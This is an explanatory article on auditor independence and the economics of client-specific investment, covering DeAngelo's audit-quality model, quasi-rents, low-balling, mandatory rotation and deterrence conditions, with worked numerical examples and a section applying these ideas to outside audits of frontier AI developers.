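# Auditor independence and client-specific investment: when fear of losing clients deters audit failure, and what this means for AI developers

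## Audits, audit failure and independence

Auditor independence is an auditor's willingness to report a problem it has found even when the audited organisation would prefer silence. The idea comes from financial accounting, where outside accountants check a company's accounts for investors and lenders. It also applies to inspectors of nursing homes, certifiers of organic food and, more recently, outside bodies that examine artificial intelligence (AI) developers. Much of the economic research on independence concerns incentives. An auditor has reason to please each client, because it wants to keep the work, but it also has reason to fear how its other clients would react if a false report came to light.

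An audit compares what an organisation does, or says about itself, with a stated standard or claim. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner examines them, such as a government agency buying software. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent outside body examines them. A third-party auditor checks a client's claims or practices for the benefit of others, and the client is the organisation being examined, whether or not it pays. In AI, people often call the third-party auditor an evaluator or assessor. Raji and colleagues note that some would call a consultant hired by the company a third party, while others would deny that the consultant provides external oversight, because the company is paying.

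### Who hires the auditor and who relies on the report

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and their own pay often depends on the results. Shareholders and lenders have to act on those statements without being able to check them. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, in its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978), gave this potential conflict between managers and readers as the reason why independent audits are necessary. (The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the largest US body of public accountants, had appointed the commission to study what the public could expect of auditors.)

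An auditor examines financial statements on behalf of outsiders, but the managers who wrote them usually hire and pay the auditor and can dismiss it. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, recall that the commission itself thought complete independence was practically impossible for this reason. In a 1984 US Supreme Court opinion, however, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the auditor's role as a "public watchdog" demands "total independence from the client at all times" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*). If the commission was right, no auditor whom the client pays can fully meet that demand, so the useful question is how far reliance on a client changes what the auditor reports.

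### Finding a problem and reporting it

The standard definition of audit quality comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined it as a joint probability, as the market assesses it: the probability that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and "report the breach", in the wording that Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote. For a client that does have a serious problem, this gives

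Q = d × r

where Q is audit quality, d is the probability that the auditor finds the problem, and r is the probability that it reports the problem once found. The first factor, d, measures competence. The second, r, measures independence.

As an example with invented figures, suppose 100 clients each have one serious problem and two auditors could examine them. The first auditor is more skilled than the second but less willing to report problems.

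| | Skilled but timid | Less skilled but candid |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of finding a problem (d) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of reporting it once found (r) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Audit quality (d × r) | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Problems reported, out of 100 | 45 | 57 |
| Problems missed | 10 | 40 |
| Problems found and suppressed | 45 | 3 |

The candid auditor overlooks four times as many problems as the timid one but still reports more. To match it, the timid auditor would have to report about 63 percent of what it finds. More training would not be enough, because raising its detection rate d from 0.90 to 1.00 adds only five reports. Raising its reporting rate r by the same ten points, from 0.50 to 0.60, adds nine.

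When an auditor withholds problems it found, readers can rely less on its clean reports. Simunic and Stein describe an auditor's name as changing how likely readers think it is that the statements contain a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to a decision. Suppose one client in ten has a serious problem and neither auditor raises false alarms. After a clean report, the chance of a serious problem falls from 10 percent to 5.8 percent if the report came from the timid auditor, and to 4.6 percent if it came from the candid one. If the timid auditor, the more skilled of the two, had reported everything it found, the figure would be 1.1 percent.

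An outsider who later learned of every bad report would count 55 from the timid auditor and 43 from the candid one, but could not tell how many problems each had missed and how many each had suppressed, because both produce the same clean report. Better tools and training help with missed problems, but only a change in incentives helps with suppression.

Going-concern reports make the auditor's reporting decision visible. US auditing standards require the auditor to consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can survive for a year beyond the date of its statements. Signs of distress such as repeated losses appear in the accounts, so much of the difficulty lies in deciding to report the doubt. According to Reynolds and Francis, clients that receive a going-concern report change auditors more often, which costs the auditor fees, but an auditor that withholds a warranted report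 risks a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

DeAngelo's economic argument bears mainly on r. It is based on quasi-rents, the future income from existing clients that an auditor stands to lose. Simunic and Stein complained that the link between that income and the chance of discovering a breach was "very vague". The complaint is fair, because fear of losing clients may make an auditor work harder, but DeAngelo does not show how much harder.

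A different objection is that finding and reporting are not fully separate. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, auditors usually become biased without knowing it, while they are still judging the evidence. The article bases this on experiments in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same file and predicted what a judge had awarded, and the plaintiffs predicted substantially higher awards. Neither paying people for accuracy nor having them write an essay for the other side made a measurable difference. The bias shrank substantially when people learned their role only after reading the file, which suggests that self-interest had affected how the others read it.

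An auditor knows who its client is before it examines the books. If the experiments carry over to auditing, dependence on a client lowers d as well as r, and an auditor that never concludes there is a problem has nothing to suppress and little reason to fear exposure. The experiments do not support the article's stronger claim that objectivity is "psychologically impossible" under present arrangements. Their participants took one side in a dispute, whereas an auditor is assigned a neutral role, even if it depends on the client for income. Auditors whose judgement is biased on average could also still issue many reports that their clients dislike.

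### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor would report what it found. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt this, such as shares in the client or a large consulting contract with it. The profession's rules address both. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities cited rules of conduct that prohibit certain relationships with a client, alongside an auditing standard that requires an "attitude of independence". A regulator can check whether an auditor owns shares in its client but has no comparable way to check the auditor's attitude.

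The commission faced the difficulty itself. The accountants' institute had appointed it and provided most of its money, and accounting firms had lent it staff. The commission wrote that its independence depended more on attitudes than on arrangements, but it described the arrangements anyway and let readers judge its independence.

Independence in fact and independence in appearance do not always coincide. An auditor with no visible tie to its client may still be unwilling to report a problem, and one that earns a large fee from a client may still report against it. DeAngelo's definition concerns audit quality as the market assesses it, so a report's value to the client that buys it depends heavily on appearance. But whether a serious problem stays hidden depends on independence in fact. Rules about appearance therefore help only to the extent that the visible ties they forbid influence what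 auditors report, which is an empirical question.

### Audit failure

An audit failure occurs when an auditor gives assurance despite a serious problem that it missed or did not report. For example, Phar-Mor, then the largest discount drugstore chain in the United States, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992 after the discovery of a fraud that had overstated its earnings by $985 million in three years, partly through inflated inventory. Its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had not detected the fraud, and a federal jury found the firm liable to a group of investors. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review article, the investors contended that the partner in charge was hungry for business, and he had begun selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. Critics thought he was too close to the client to stay sceptical. On this account, his lack of independence led to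 the failure to detect the fraud.

Phar-Mor was an audit failure because its auditor approved unreliable financial statements, not because the company went bankrupt. A chain that lost its customers and reported its losses accurately could still go bankrupt after a sound audit, since the auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements are reliable, not on whether the business is healthy. People often confuse business failure with audit failure. After the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics asked why auditors had not seen that so many of their clients were about to fail, while the profession complained that plaintiffs who had invested badly were looking for someone rich to sue.

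Inspectors call an audit deficient when the auditor's work falls short of the standards. The opinion may still be correct, since most clients have no serious misstatement to find. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) compares inspection deficiencies with the accuracy of audit opinions in the United States. The chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors there, had called a 46 percent rate of inspection deficiencies "unacceptably high". Yet Doxey and colleagues judge the accuracy of audit opinions to be extraordinarily high, and they estimate the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements at about 2.5 basis points, or 0.025 percent, of average annual market value. This estimate can include only errors that companies later disclosed, not audit failures that nobody discovered, so it is best read as a minimum.

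What counts as an audit failure also depends on what the auditor undertook to find. In the 1970s, users of financial statements expected auditors to look out for fraud and illegal conduct by management, and believed auditors were doing less than that. The Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities found these expectations generally reasonable and held auditors and those who prepare the accounts mostly responsible for closing the gap.

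### What an audit of an AI developer covers

A frontier developer is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. They propose that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify these companies' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards.

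The subject matter is much wider than the model. It includes the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and controls on who may use it. It includes security, above all the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model without its safeguards. It also includes governance, which covers who decides on a release, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff follow the written policy. Brundage and colleagues add computing hardware, because records of how a company uses its chips can reveal a large training run or an unannounced internal system.

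A capability test is narrower than an audit because it measures only what a model can do under set conditions, such as whether it can write working code to break into a computer. An accurate result can still mislead anyone who treats it as a judgment of the company. The tested model may be the best behaved of many, while an internal version runs with fewer restrictions. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool the week after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and the company may defend its public product well but its training systems poorly. An audit can use capability tests as evidence, but the auditor must also establish that the tested system matches the one in use and that the company's other activities do not undermine the result.

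DeAngelo's two probabilities also apply to AI audits, where a "breach" is a false safety claim or an unmet standard, but both depend more on the client's cooperation. The auditor's access limits d, the probability of finding a breach. In the lightest of the four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, an auditor spends a few weeks querying a system and reading selected documents, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor can find glaring gaps between policy and documentation, but even a skilled auditor would miss undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. Only the highest level is meant to rule out significant deception by the client, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

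An audit's scope matters as much as the auditor's access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, has long tested face-recognition systems, and Raji and colleagues count these tests as an audit failure. Until 2019 the regular tests did not measure differences between demographic groups, so they missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. More willingness to report problems would not have helped, because the testers had not looked for these differences.

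Developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An evaluator who finds a problem and is willing to report it may therefore lack permission to publish it, which lowers r just as reluctance to report would.

These questions became urgent in 2026, when leading AI developers publicly promised to accept outside checks that had until then only been proposed. By autumn they had made this promise in a voluntary White House accord and had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. In January, Brundage and colleagues had found that evaluators still depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

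## Client-specific investment and the income it protects

An auditor that takes on a new client must first learn how the client makes its money, how transactions pass through its systems and where its internal controls are weak. It must also judge whether the people who prepare the accounts are able and honest. Chu, Simunic and colleagues (2014), in *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets*, treat this learning as the start-up cost of an audit. A client that changes auditors also bears costs, because its staff must compare bids and then teach a new team how the company works.

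Client-specific investment is spending on knowledge, staff, tools or security arrangements that has value only while the auditor serves that client. Money spent learning how one bank's ledgers fit together after a merger is client-specific, while money spent learning how banks value their loans is not, because the auditor can use that knowledge at any bank. Economists call client-specific spending sunk because the auditor cannot get the money back by leaving the client or selling what it has learned.

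Individual people hold much of this knowledge. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, Casella Waste Systems first engaged KPMG and then moved to PricewaterhouseCoopers, which took over Andersen's Boston office. Some former Andersen clients changed firms in this way but kept their old audit team.

The incumbent auditor has already paid the start-up cost of learning the client's business, which a rival would still have to pay. The incumbent can therefore charge more than the audit now costs it without losing the client. This excess is its quasi-rent, the income it expects from an existing client above the avoidable cost of serving it. Avoidable cost excludes the start-up cost, which the auditor has already spent. The auditor would lose the quasi-rent if the client dismissed it.

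### A worked example

Chu and colleagues restate the pricing model that DeAngelo published in 1981. It needs four quantities, shown here with invented figures.

| Quantity | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the audit | A | $1,000,000 |
| Auditor's start-up cost | K | $300,000 |
| Client's own cost of changing auditors | S | $140,000 |
| Yearly discount rate | i | 10 percent |

Suppose that the client stays indefinitely, and that auditors compete for it until the winner expects only to break even over the whole engagement. The first-year fee, F₁, and the fee in each later year, F, must then satisfy

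(F₁ − A − K) + (F − A)/i = 0

The first term is the auditor's first-year profit or loss, and the second is the present value of its profits in all later years.

Competition limits the later fee. A client that stays pays F this year. A client that leaves pays a rival's first-year fee F₁ plus its own switching cost S, and from the following year it pays F again, now to the rival. The highest fee that keeps the client is therefore F = F₁ + S. Combining the two equations gives

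F = A + i(K + S)/(1 + i)

With the example's figures, the first-year fee is $900,000 and the later fee $1,040,000.

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $900,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Auditor's cost | $1,300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$400,000 | +$40,000 |

At a discount rate of 10 percent, $40,000 a year from the second year onwards is worth $400,000 in the first year, so the auditor just recovers its initial loss. A rival would have to charge less than $900,000 in the first year to win the client, and it would lose money at that price.

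The yearly quasi-rent of $40,000 is small beside a fee of over a million dollars, but an auditor who loses the client loses it in every future year. At the start of any year after the first, the right to earn $40,000 now and every year after is worth $440,000, which is the start-up cost plus the client's switching cost. Whatever figures are used in the model, when the incumbent charges the highest fee that keeps the client, the value of its income at risk equals the cost of replacing it.

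### Low-balling

Low-balling means bidding below cost to win a new client. DeAngelo explains it without assuming a predatory motive. Auditors know that whoever wins the client will earn quasi-rents later, so they compete for that income by lowering their initial bids. In the example, this pushes the first-year fee $400,000 below first-year cost.

US legislators and regulators have worried about the practice since at least the 1970s. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, describe fears that an auditor with a low fee might skimp on the work, and that it might be lenient to keep the client long enough to recoup its losses.

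DeAngelo accepted that the incumbent has something to lose but denied that the discount is the reason. By the second year the auditor has already lost the $400,000, whatever it does next. Dismissal would cost it $440,000 of future income, the same amount it would cost an auditor that had made no loss in the first year. Barua and colleagues raise the same objection to the regulators' argument. Past losses may still influence a partner whose standing in the firm depends on turning a loss-making client into a profitable one. Even so, the discount is the wrong target for a regulator worried about independence, who should look at expected future income whether or not the auditor began with a low bid.

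In the model, a ban on below-cost bids would even increase the threat. If every new auditor had to charge at least its full first-year cost of $1.3 million, a client that left would pay that amount plus $140,000 in costs of its own. The incumbent could charge $1.44 million a year, which would raise its annual quasi-rent from $40,000 to $440,000. Rivals would probably compete in other ways, such as offering free extra work, so a real ban would have a smaller effect, but it would still protect incumbents from the competition that holds their fees down.

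Barua and colleagues argue that a measurement error explains most of the evidence for first-year discounts, which researchers had long considered well established. They surveyed 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018, and 27 of them reported statistically significant discounts. When a company changes auditors during the year, the old auditor has usually already reviewed one or more quarterly accounts. US rules require the company to disclose only the new auditor's fee, which therefore often covers only part of a year's work. Comparing that fee with a full-year fee makes it look discounted.

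Barua and colleagues examined 46,970 company-years from 2004 to 2015, including 3,102 first-year audits. When they measured fees as most earlier researchers had, they also found large discounts. They then restricted the sample to the 38 percent of switching companies that disclosed both auditors' fees, looked at the new auditor's first full year, and adjusted for the date of its appointment. None of these corrected comparisons showed a discount. On average, companies paid more in the year of a change, which Barua and colleagues think makes sense because the new auditor has to repeat some of the old auditor's work.

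This result damages the usual account of low-balling more than it damages the theory of quasi-rents. In DeAngelo's model, the gap between the first fee and later ones equals S, the client's switching cost, and does not depend on the auditor's start-up cost. If S were zero in the example, the fee would be about $1,027,000 in every year, including the first. The auditor would still lose about $273,000 at the start and earn a quasi-rent afterwards, although the fees would show no first-year discount. A first-year fee above the later ones does conflict with the model's assumption of perfect competition, since it suggests that new auditors recover some of their start-up cost at once. Even then, the incumbent's later fees depend on what it would cost to replace it, as Chu and colleagues point out, so an auditor that made money from the start can still have a good deal to lose.

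Averages can also hide a minority of deep discounts. Cho, Kwon and Krishnan (2020), in *Audit fee lowballing*, reserve the term low-balling for discounts of at least 30 percent. Barua and colleagues found no link between first-year discounts and worse audits, which they measured using later corrections to the accounts, going-concern reports, adverse opinions on internal controls and unusual accounting adjustments. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found more official sanctions for problem audits of Chinese companies after discounts, but only when the partners who signed the audit had also changed.

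Low-balling can also arise in a market with no built-in switching costs. *A multiperiod model and experimental evidence of independence* explains it by two conditions: audits differ in cost and quality, and an incumbent auditor and its client know more than outsiders about how they will differ in future. Participants low-balled strongly in the study's sixteen laboratory markets, which had several buyers and sellers. Low bids are therefore weak evidence of how much an auditor has invested in a client, since an information advantage can also produce them.

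### When a threat of dismissal has force

Start-up and switching costs give both the client and the auditor a reason to stay together. In the example, keeping the relationship saves them $440,000 in total, and the yearly fee determines how they divide it. The table shows what each would lose if the client dismissed the auditor at the start of a later year, assuming the present fee would otherwise continue and the successor would charge the prices worked out above.

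| Incumbent's yearly fee | Auditor's loss | Client's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $0 | $440,000 |
| $1,020,000 | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| $1,040,000 | $440,000 | $0 |

An auditor that earns only its costs can ignore a threat of dismissal, and the client would hurt itself by carrying it out. Switching costs let the incumbent auditor charge more than that. But if it charges as much as the client will bear, it has the most to lose from dismissal and the client loses nothing by leaving, so the client can use the threat to influence the report.

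Chu and colleagues found fee patterns that fit this account in data on US public companies from 2000 to 2011. They argued that a large client can move only to an audit office big enough to take it on, so it has fewer alternatives than a small client in the same city and industry. Clients with fewer alternatives paid their current auditor more. Auditors charged less when a much larger competitor operated in the same local market, presumably because that competitor could easily take on the client. The test is indirect because it infers switching costs from the sizes of clients and audit offices. A high fee may also reflect a difficult audit, in which case the auditor would lose far less profit than revenue if the client left.

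A client's threat to dismiss its auditor is also weaker if any competent auditor would report the problem, because the client gains nothing by hiring another one. Dismissal helps the client hide the problem only if the successor is likely to miss it or accept the client's view. That is much more plausible for a going-concern judgment, on which honest auditors can differ, than for a bank account that does not exist. Some companies do look for agreeable auditors, a practice known as opinion shopping. Vivien Beattie, a British accounting researcher, listed it among recent changes in the UK audit market in the 1990s, along with more competitive tendering and aggressive renegotiation of fees. Her earlier work with Stella Fearnley had found that relationships between listed companies and their auditors were becoming less stable, so switching costs evidently did not stop clients who were determined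 to leave.

Investors may also draw conclusions about a company's finances when it replaces its auditor, which Dye (1991) modelled in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*. If the company and the auditor know the same things, and the accounts can convey them, the company generally never replaces the auditor. If the company knows more than its auditor and the accounts reflect only what the auditor knows, replacement becomes more likely the more favourable the company's information is and the less favourable the auditor's. A company with good prospects may therefore dismiss a pessimistic auditor even though it has nothing to hide. Dye also explains low-balling by its effect on what auditors are willing to attest rather than by the higher cost of a first audit. On this view, an auditor's fear of dismissal depends not only on the size of the quasi-rent but also on what each side knows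 and what investors can infer.

An auditor's future income from a client can even support honest reporting, depending on who controls it. Lee and Gu (1998), in *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence*, modelled an owner, a manager and an auditor, where the manager may pay the auditor to mislead the owner. They found that combining low initial fees with legal liability for the auditor was efficient. A plausible reading is that an auditor who starts on low fees and expects to profit later has reason to please whoever can end the engagement, which encourages honest reporting if that person is the owner but silence if it is the manager.

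Switching costs do not always increase an auditor's quasi-rent. *Imperfect Competition in Audit Markets and Its Effect on the Demand for Audit-Related Services* (1995) considers a market in which an incumbent earns extra income because its costs are lower than those of other accounting firms. In that case, switching costs may reduce the extra income, which benefits the client. High switching costs are therefore only weak evidence that an auditor has much to lose if the client leaves.

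### What long engagements show

*Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2013) estimates that a US public company had about a 95 percent chance of renewing its auditor each year between 2008 and 2010. If every company had the same 5 percent chance of leaving each year, the average engagement would last 20 years. The high renewal rate fits the theory of client-specific investment, but Gerakos and Syverson note that other advantages of a particular match could explain it equally well. A company might stay because its auditor has learned the business, because the two suited each other from the start, or because the auditor is easy to deal with.

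It is harder to say whether long engagements become more profitable. The model predicts that profit jumps after the first year and that the auditor earns a constant quasi-rent from then on. But companies publish the fees they pay their auditors, while audit firms don't publish their costs. Barua and colleagues find that fees are higher in the year a company changes auditors. This does not contradict the predicted jump, since the auditor's costs are higher that year too, but it does mean that researchers cannot infer the profit on an engagement from the fee alone.

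The effect of tenure on audit quality is ambiguous in theory, because tenure can affect both of DeAngelo's probabilities. A new auditor knows the client less well, so it is less likely to find a problem. If audit failures clustered in the first years of engagements, this would be the likely reason. But a new auditor also has a full quasi-rent ahead of it, so its incentive to please the client is no weaker than a long-serving auditor's. In the example, dismissal costs the auditor $440,000 whether it comes after one year or fifteen. On these assumptions, long tenure improves detection and leaves the financial incentive to suppress a finding unchanged. The argument that auditors grow too close to old clients therefore has to depend on a non-financial cause, such as friendship or habit.

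Comparing old and new engagements cannot settle whether long engagements improve audit quality, because clients and auditors do not stay together at random. *The Auditor Selection Process* (Vandennieuwenhuysen, 2024) measured how well an audit partner's earlier experience matched a client's characteristics. It found some evidence that better-matched pairs had higher audit quality, and they also stayed together longer. Some of the apparent benefit of a long engagement may therefore come from a good match that existed from the start.

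### Mandatory rotation

Mandatory rotation requires a company to change its audit firm after a fixed number of years. Supporters hope that an auditor that must leave a client anyway will have no reason to please it. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) hypothesised that rotation would shift bargaining power from clients to auditors, who would stop low-balling, charge more and issue going-concern reports without worrying about their tenure.

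In the worked example, suppose the law limits each engagement to four years, although a client may still leave earlier and start a new four-year term with a rival. Auditors then have only three years after the first to recover their start-up cost. The first-year fee rises from $900,000 to about $986,000, still well below cost, and the fee in later years rises from $1,040,000 to about $1,126,000. The yearly quasi-rent more than triples, to about $126,000, but lasts at most three years.

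| Auditor issues its report at the end of | Future income at risk without rotation | Future income at risk with a four-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $440,000 | $345,000 |
| Year 2 | $440,000 | $241,000 |
| Year 3 | $440,000 | $126,000 |
| Year 4 | $440,000 | $0 |

In this example, the auditor still low-balls, contrary to the hypothesis of Aier and colleagues, and still has most of the first-year incentive to please the client. That incentive is absent only for the final report, and only if the auditor does not hope to return after a break or sell the client other services. The client's average yearly bill, including its own switching costs, also rises by about 8 percent, because the client pays for a new auditor's learning every four years.

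Gerakos and Syverson estimated what mandatory auditor rotation would cost companies across the US market. They inferred from companies' choices how much they would pay to keep an existing auditor, then calculated what they would lose if the law forced them to change. Rotation after ten years would cost companies $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion a year. Rotation after four years would cost $4.3 billion to $5.5 billion, or 39 to 50 percent of the $11 billion that all public companies paid in audit fees in 2010. The higher figure in each range allows for auditors raising their prices in response.

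These figures are simulated because the United States had no such rule, and Gerakos and Syverson did not try to measure the benefits. Their method also does not distinguish between a company that would pay to keep an auditor who knows its business and one that would pay to keep an auditor who asks few questions. Losing the second kind of auditor hurts the company's managers but may benefit its investors, so the figures probably overstate the loss to society. Mandatory rotation nonetheless met political hostility in the United States, where the House Financial Services Committee voted unanimously in June 2013 for a bill to stop the audit regulator from requiring it.

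In the Netherlands, where companies must rotate auditors, Vandennieuwenhuysen studied how eight large companies chose theirs. They ran formal tenders with scorecards, but saw little difference in quality between the bidders and gave more weight to how well they would get on with them. Managers took part in every step, although regulators had wanted to reduce their influence. He suggests that rotation may add the cost of building new relationships and reduce client-specific knowledge. His interviews also suggest a weakness in the case for rotation, because each forced change starts another contest in which auditors try to win over the managers they will examine. The interviews do not measure whether auditors reported more problems. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020) reviewed reforms in several countries in *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle* and were also not entirely convinced by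 rotation.

Rotation that removes the quasi-rent also removes the auditor's knowledge of the client, because the same investment creates both. Under a four-year limit, at least one audit in four is a first-year audit, compared with about one in twenty when 95 percent of clients renew. Whether rotation is worthwhile depends on how fast auditors learn. Suppose that an experienced auditor finds 90 percent of serious problems, a new one finds 70 percent, and both report 80 percent of what they find. If learning takes one year, the reporting rate must rise to 84 percent to maintain overall audit quality under a four-year limit. If learning takes three years, it must rise to 93 percent.

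Nobody has a firm figure for that learning time. Simunic and Stein objected in 1986 that no one had shown a significant learning curve in auditing, and in 2014 Chu and colleagues still knew of no research that had directly measured the costs of changing auditors.

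## When the risk of losing other clients deters a false report

An auditor that conceals a client's problem protects its expected income from that client but risks its expected income from all the others. If the concealment is discovered, the other clients may decide that the auditor's signature is no longer worth paying for. DeAngelo argued that this risk grows with the number of clients and can outweigh the wish to please any one of them. She concluded that audit quality depends on the size of the audit firm, even when large and small firms start with the same technology.

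### The auditor-size argument

As Simunic and Stein retell it, the argument has five steps:

1. An auditor has to learn each client's business, so an incumbent earns a quasi-rent.
2. A client that dismisses its auditor takes that quasi-rent away, which gives the client power over the report.
3. An auditor with several clients earns a quasi-rent from each.
4. If it gives in to one client and the others find out, it may lose them too.
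5. An auditor with more clients therefore has more to lose by giving in, while any one client can threaten it with no more than before.

The first two steps alone suggest that auditors will give in. When the other three are added, the same quasi-rents serve as what Simunic and Stein call a "collateral bond", which the auditor forfeits if it breaks its promise. According to Reynolds and Francis, researchers have since used the argument to distinguish the few giant accounting firms, for which no single client is a significant source of revenue, from smaller ones.

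Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic because everything in it follows from an assumed learning curve and competitive bidding. They also thought the fourth step was extreme, since it has a cheating auditor lose every client. In practice, an auditor with a damaged reputation might keep most of its clients, or keep them at lower fees. The argument can still hold if the loss is partial, but then the size of the loss matters as much as the number of clients.

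The bond consists of future income, so it shrinks only when the end of the engagement is in sight, as it is under mandatory rotation. A further objection is that the bond weakens as the auditor recovers its first-year discount, but unrecovered costs are not part of the bond.

### Future income as a guarantee of quality

DeAngelo's argument belongs to a wider theory of why sellers keep promises that no court enforces. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, modeled buyers who cannot judge a product before buying it, except to see that it meets a low minimum. In their model, if a seller cheats one buyer, all the others hear of it and never again trust that seller's claims of high quality.

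Even this is not enough to keep sellers honest. When competition drives the price down to the cost of a good product, an honest seller earns nothing above its costs. It then has nothing to lose when its customers leave, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality. A higher price solves the problem by giving the seller future profits to protect. In Klein and Leffler's model a seller stays honest if

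C / H < (1 + i) / i

where C is the profit from one period of cheating, H is the profit from one period of honest trade, and i is the interest rate per period. At an interest rate of 5 percent, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest profit. At 20 percent, six times is enough.

High profits attract new sellers, who cannot win customers by cutting prices because buyers would take a low price as a sign that the seller meant to cheat. New sellers compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a costly sign bearing the seller's name. Every seller ends up earning only a normal return on its whole investment, but still has something to lose if customers leave. For DeAngelo's auditors, the first-year loss serves the same purpose as the sign.

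The guarantee is weaker in auditing for two reasons. First, the customers who are cheated in Klein and Leffler's market are the ones who stop buying, whereas a false audit report deceives investors and lenders, and the managers who hired the auditor may have wanted that report. Second, a shopkeeper's spending on a sign backs the shop's promise to every customer, but an auditor's spending on learning one client's business also lets that client threaten to leave and make the investment worthless.

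### The deterrence condition

According to Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez, an auditor gives in to a client if the quasi-rent from that client is larger than the probability of a scandal multiplied by the combined quasi-rents from the auditor's other clients. If the probability is 10 percent and every client brings the same quasi-rent, an auditor with fewer than ten other clients gives in.

Their version assumes that refusing always costs the auditor the client, and that a scandal always costs it all the others. A more general condition drops both assumptions and adds penalties. Reporting a problem pays when

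d × q ≤ p × (q + a × R + L)

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Quasi-rent from this client | 1 |
| d | Added chance of dismissal if the auditor reports the problem | 0.5 |
| p | Chance that concealment comes to light | 0.1 |
| R | Quasi-rents from all other clients together | number of other clients |
| a | Share of R that the auditor then loses | 0.5 |
| L | Other penalties, such as fines, damages or loss of a licence | 0 |

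(The letter d stood for the probability of finding a problem in the formula for audit quality. From here on it stands for the added chance of dismissal.)

The left side is the expected cost of reporting, which makes the auditor more likely to lose the client and, with it, q. The right side is the expected cost of concealment. If the truth comes out, the auditor loses this client anyway, loses part of its income from other clients, and pays any penalties. All amounts are present values, and the auditor cares only about expected income.

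With the illustrative values, an auditor is five times as likely to lose the client after an adverse report as to be exposed after concealment. To deter concealment, exposure must therefore cost the auditor at least five times what the client is worth. An auditor with nine equal clients would lose the client in question and half the value of the other eight, for a total of five times the value of one client, which is just enough. An auditor with five clients would lose only three times that value, so other penalties must add at least twice the value of one client, or 2q.

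Without other penalties, the condition also sets a limit on how much of the auditor's total quasi-rents one client can account for:

largest safe share = (p × a) / (d − p + p × a)

With the illustrative values, the limit is one ninth, or about 11 percent. It is sensitive to all three values, none of which is an estimate.

| Change from the illustrative values | Largest safe share | Equal clients needed |
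|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 9 |
| Exposure half as likely (p = 0.05) | 5% | 19 |
| Exposure twice as likely (p = 0.2) | 25% | 4 |
| Others take away a tenth of their value (a = 0.1) | 2% | 41 |
| All other clients leave (a = 1) | 20% | 5 |
| Adverse report always leads to dismissal (d = 1) | 5% | 19 |
| Dismissal half as likely (d = 0.25) | 25% | 4 |

If exposure after concealment is at least as likely as dismissal after reporting, reporting is in the interest of even an auditor with a single client, because concealment is no better at keeping that client. Otherwise, an auditor with one client and no other penalties to fear does better by giving in to the client.

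R includes only existing clients because in DeAngelo's model an auditor expects to break even on a new one. An auditor that hopes to grow has more to lose only if it expects to profit from new clients, perhaps because it has few rivals. The condition also leaves out how other clients respond to an honest adverse report. Some may value a candid auditor, while managers with something to hide may avoid one.

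### Clients of unequal value

An auditor with nine clients can still depend heavily on one of them. Suppose one client is worth 5 and the other eight are worth 0.5 each, which gives the same total of 9 as the nine equal clients.

| | Large client | Each small client |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-rent (q) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Quasi-rents from the others (R) | 4 | 8.5 |
| Expected cost of reporting | 2.5 | 0.25 |
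| Expected cost of concealment | 0.7 | 0.475 |
| Does reporting pay? | No | Yes |

The auditor will stand up to any of its small clients, because giving in would also risk the large client's income, but it will give in to the large client. Even if exposure drove every other client away, the expected cost of concealment would rise only to 0.9, too little to make reporting worthwhile. To deter concealment, other penalties would have to be worth 18, twice the auditor's income from all its clients, and it might well be unable to pay them.

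An auditor's independence therefore depends on how its income is spread across clients, not on the total. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) bases a general theory of private quality assurance in auditing on quasi-rents, with the diversification of fee income as the key ingredient. An auditor can become less independent without losing a client if one client grows and provides a larger share of its fees.

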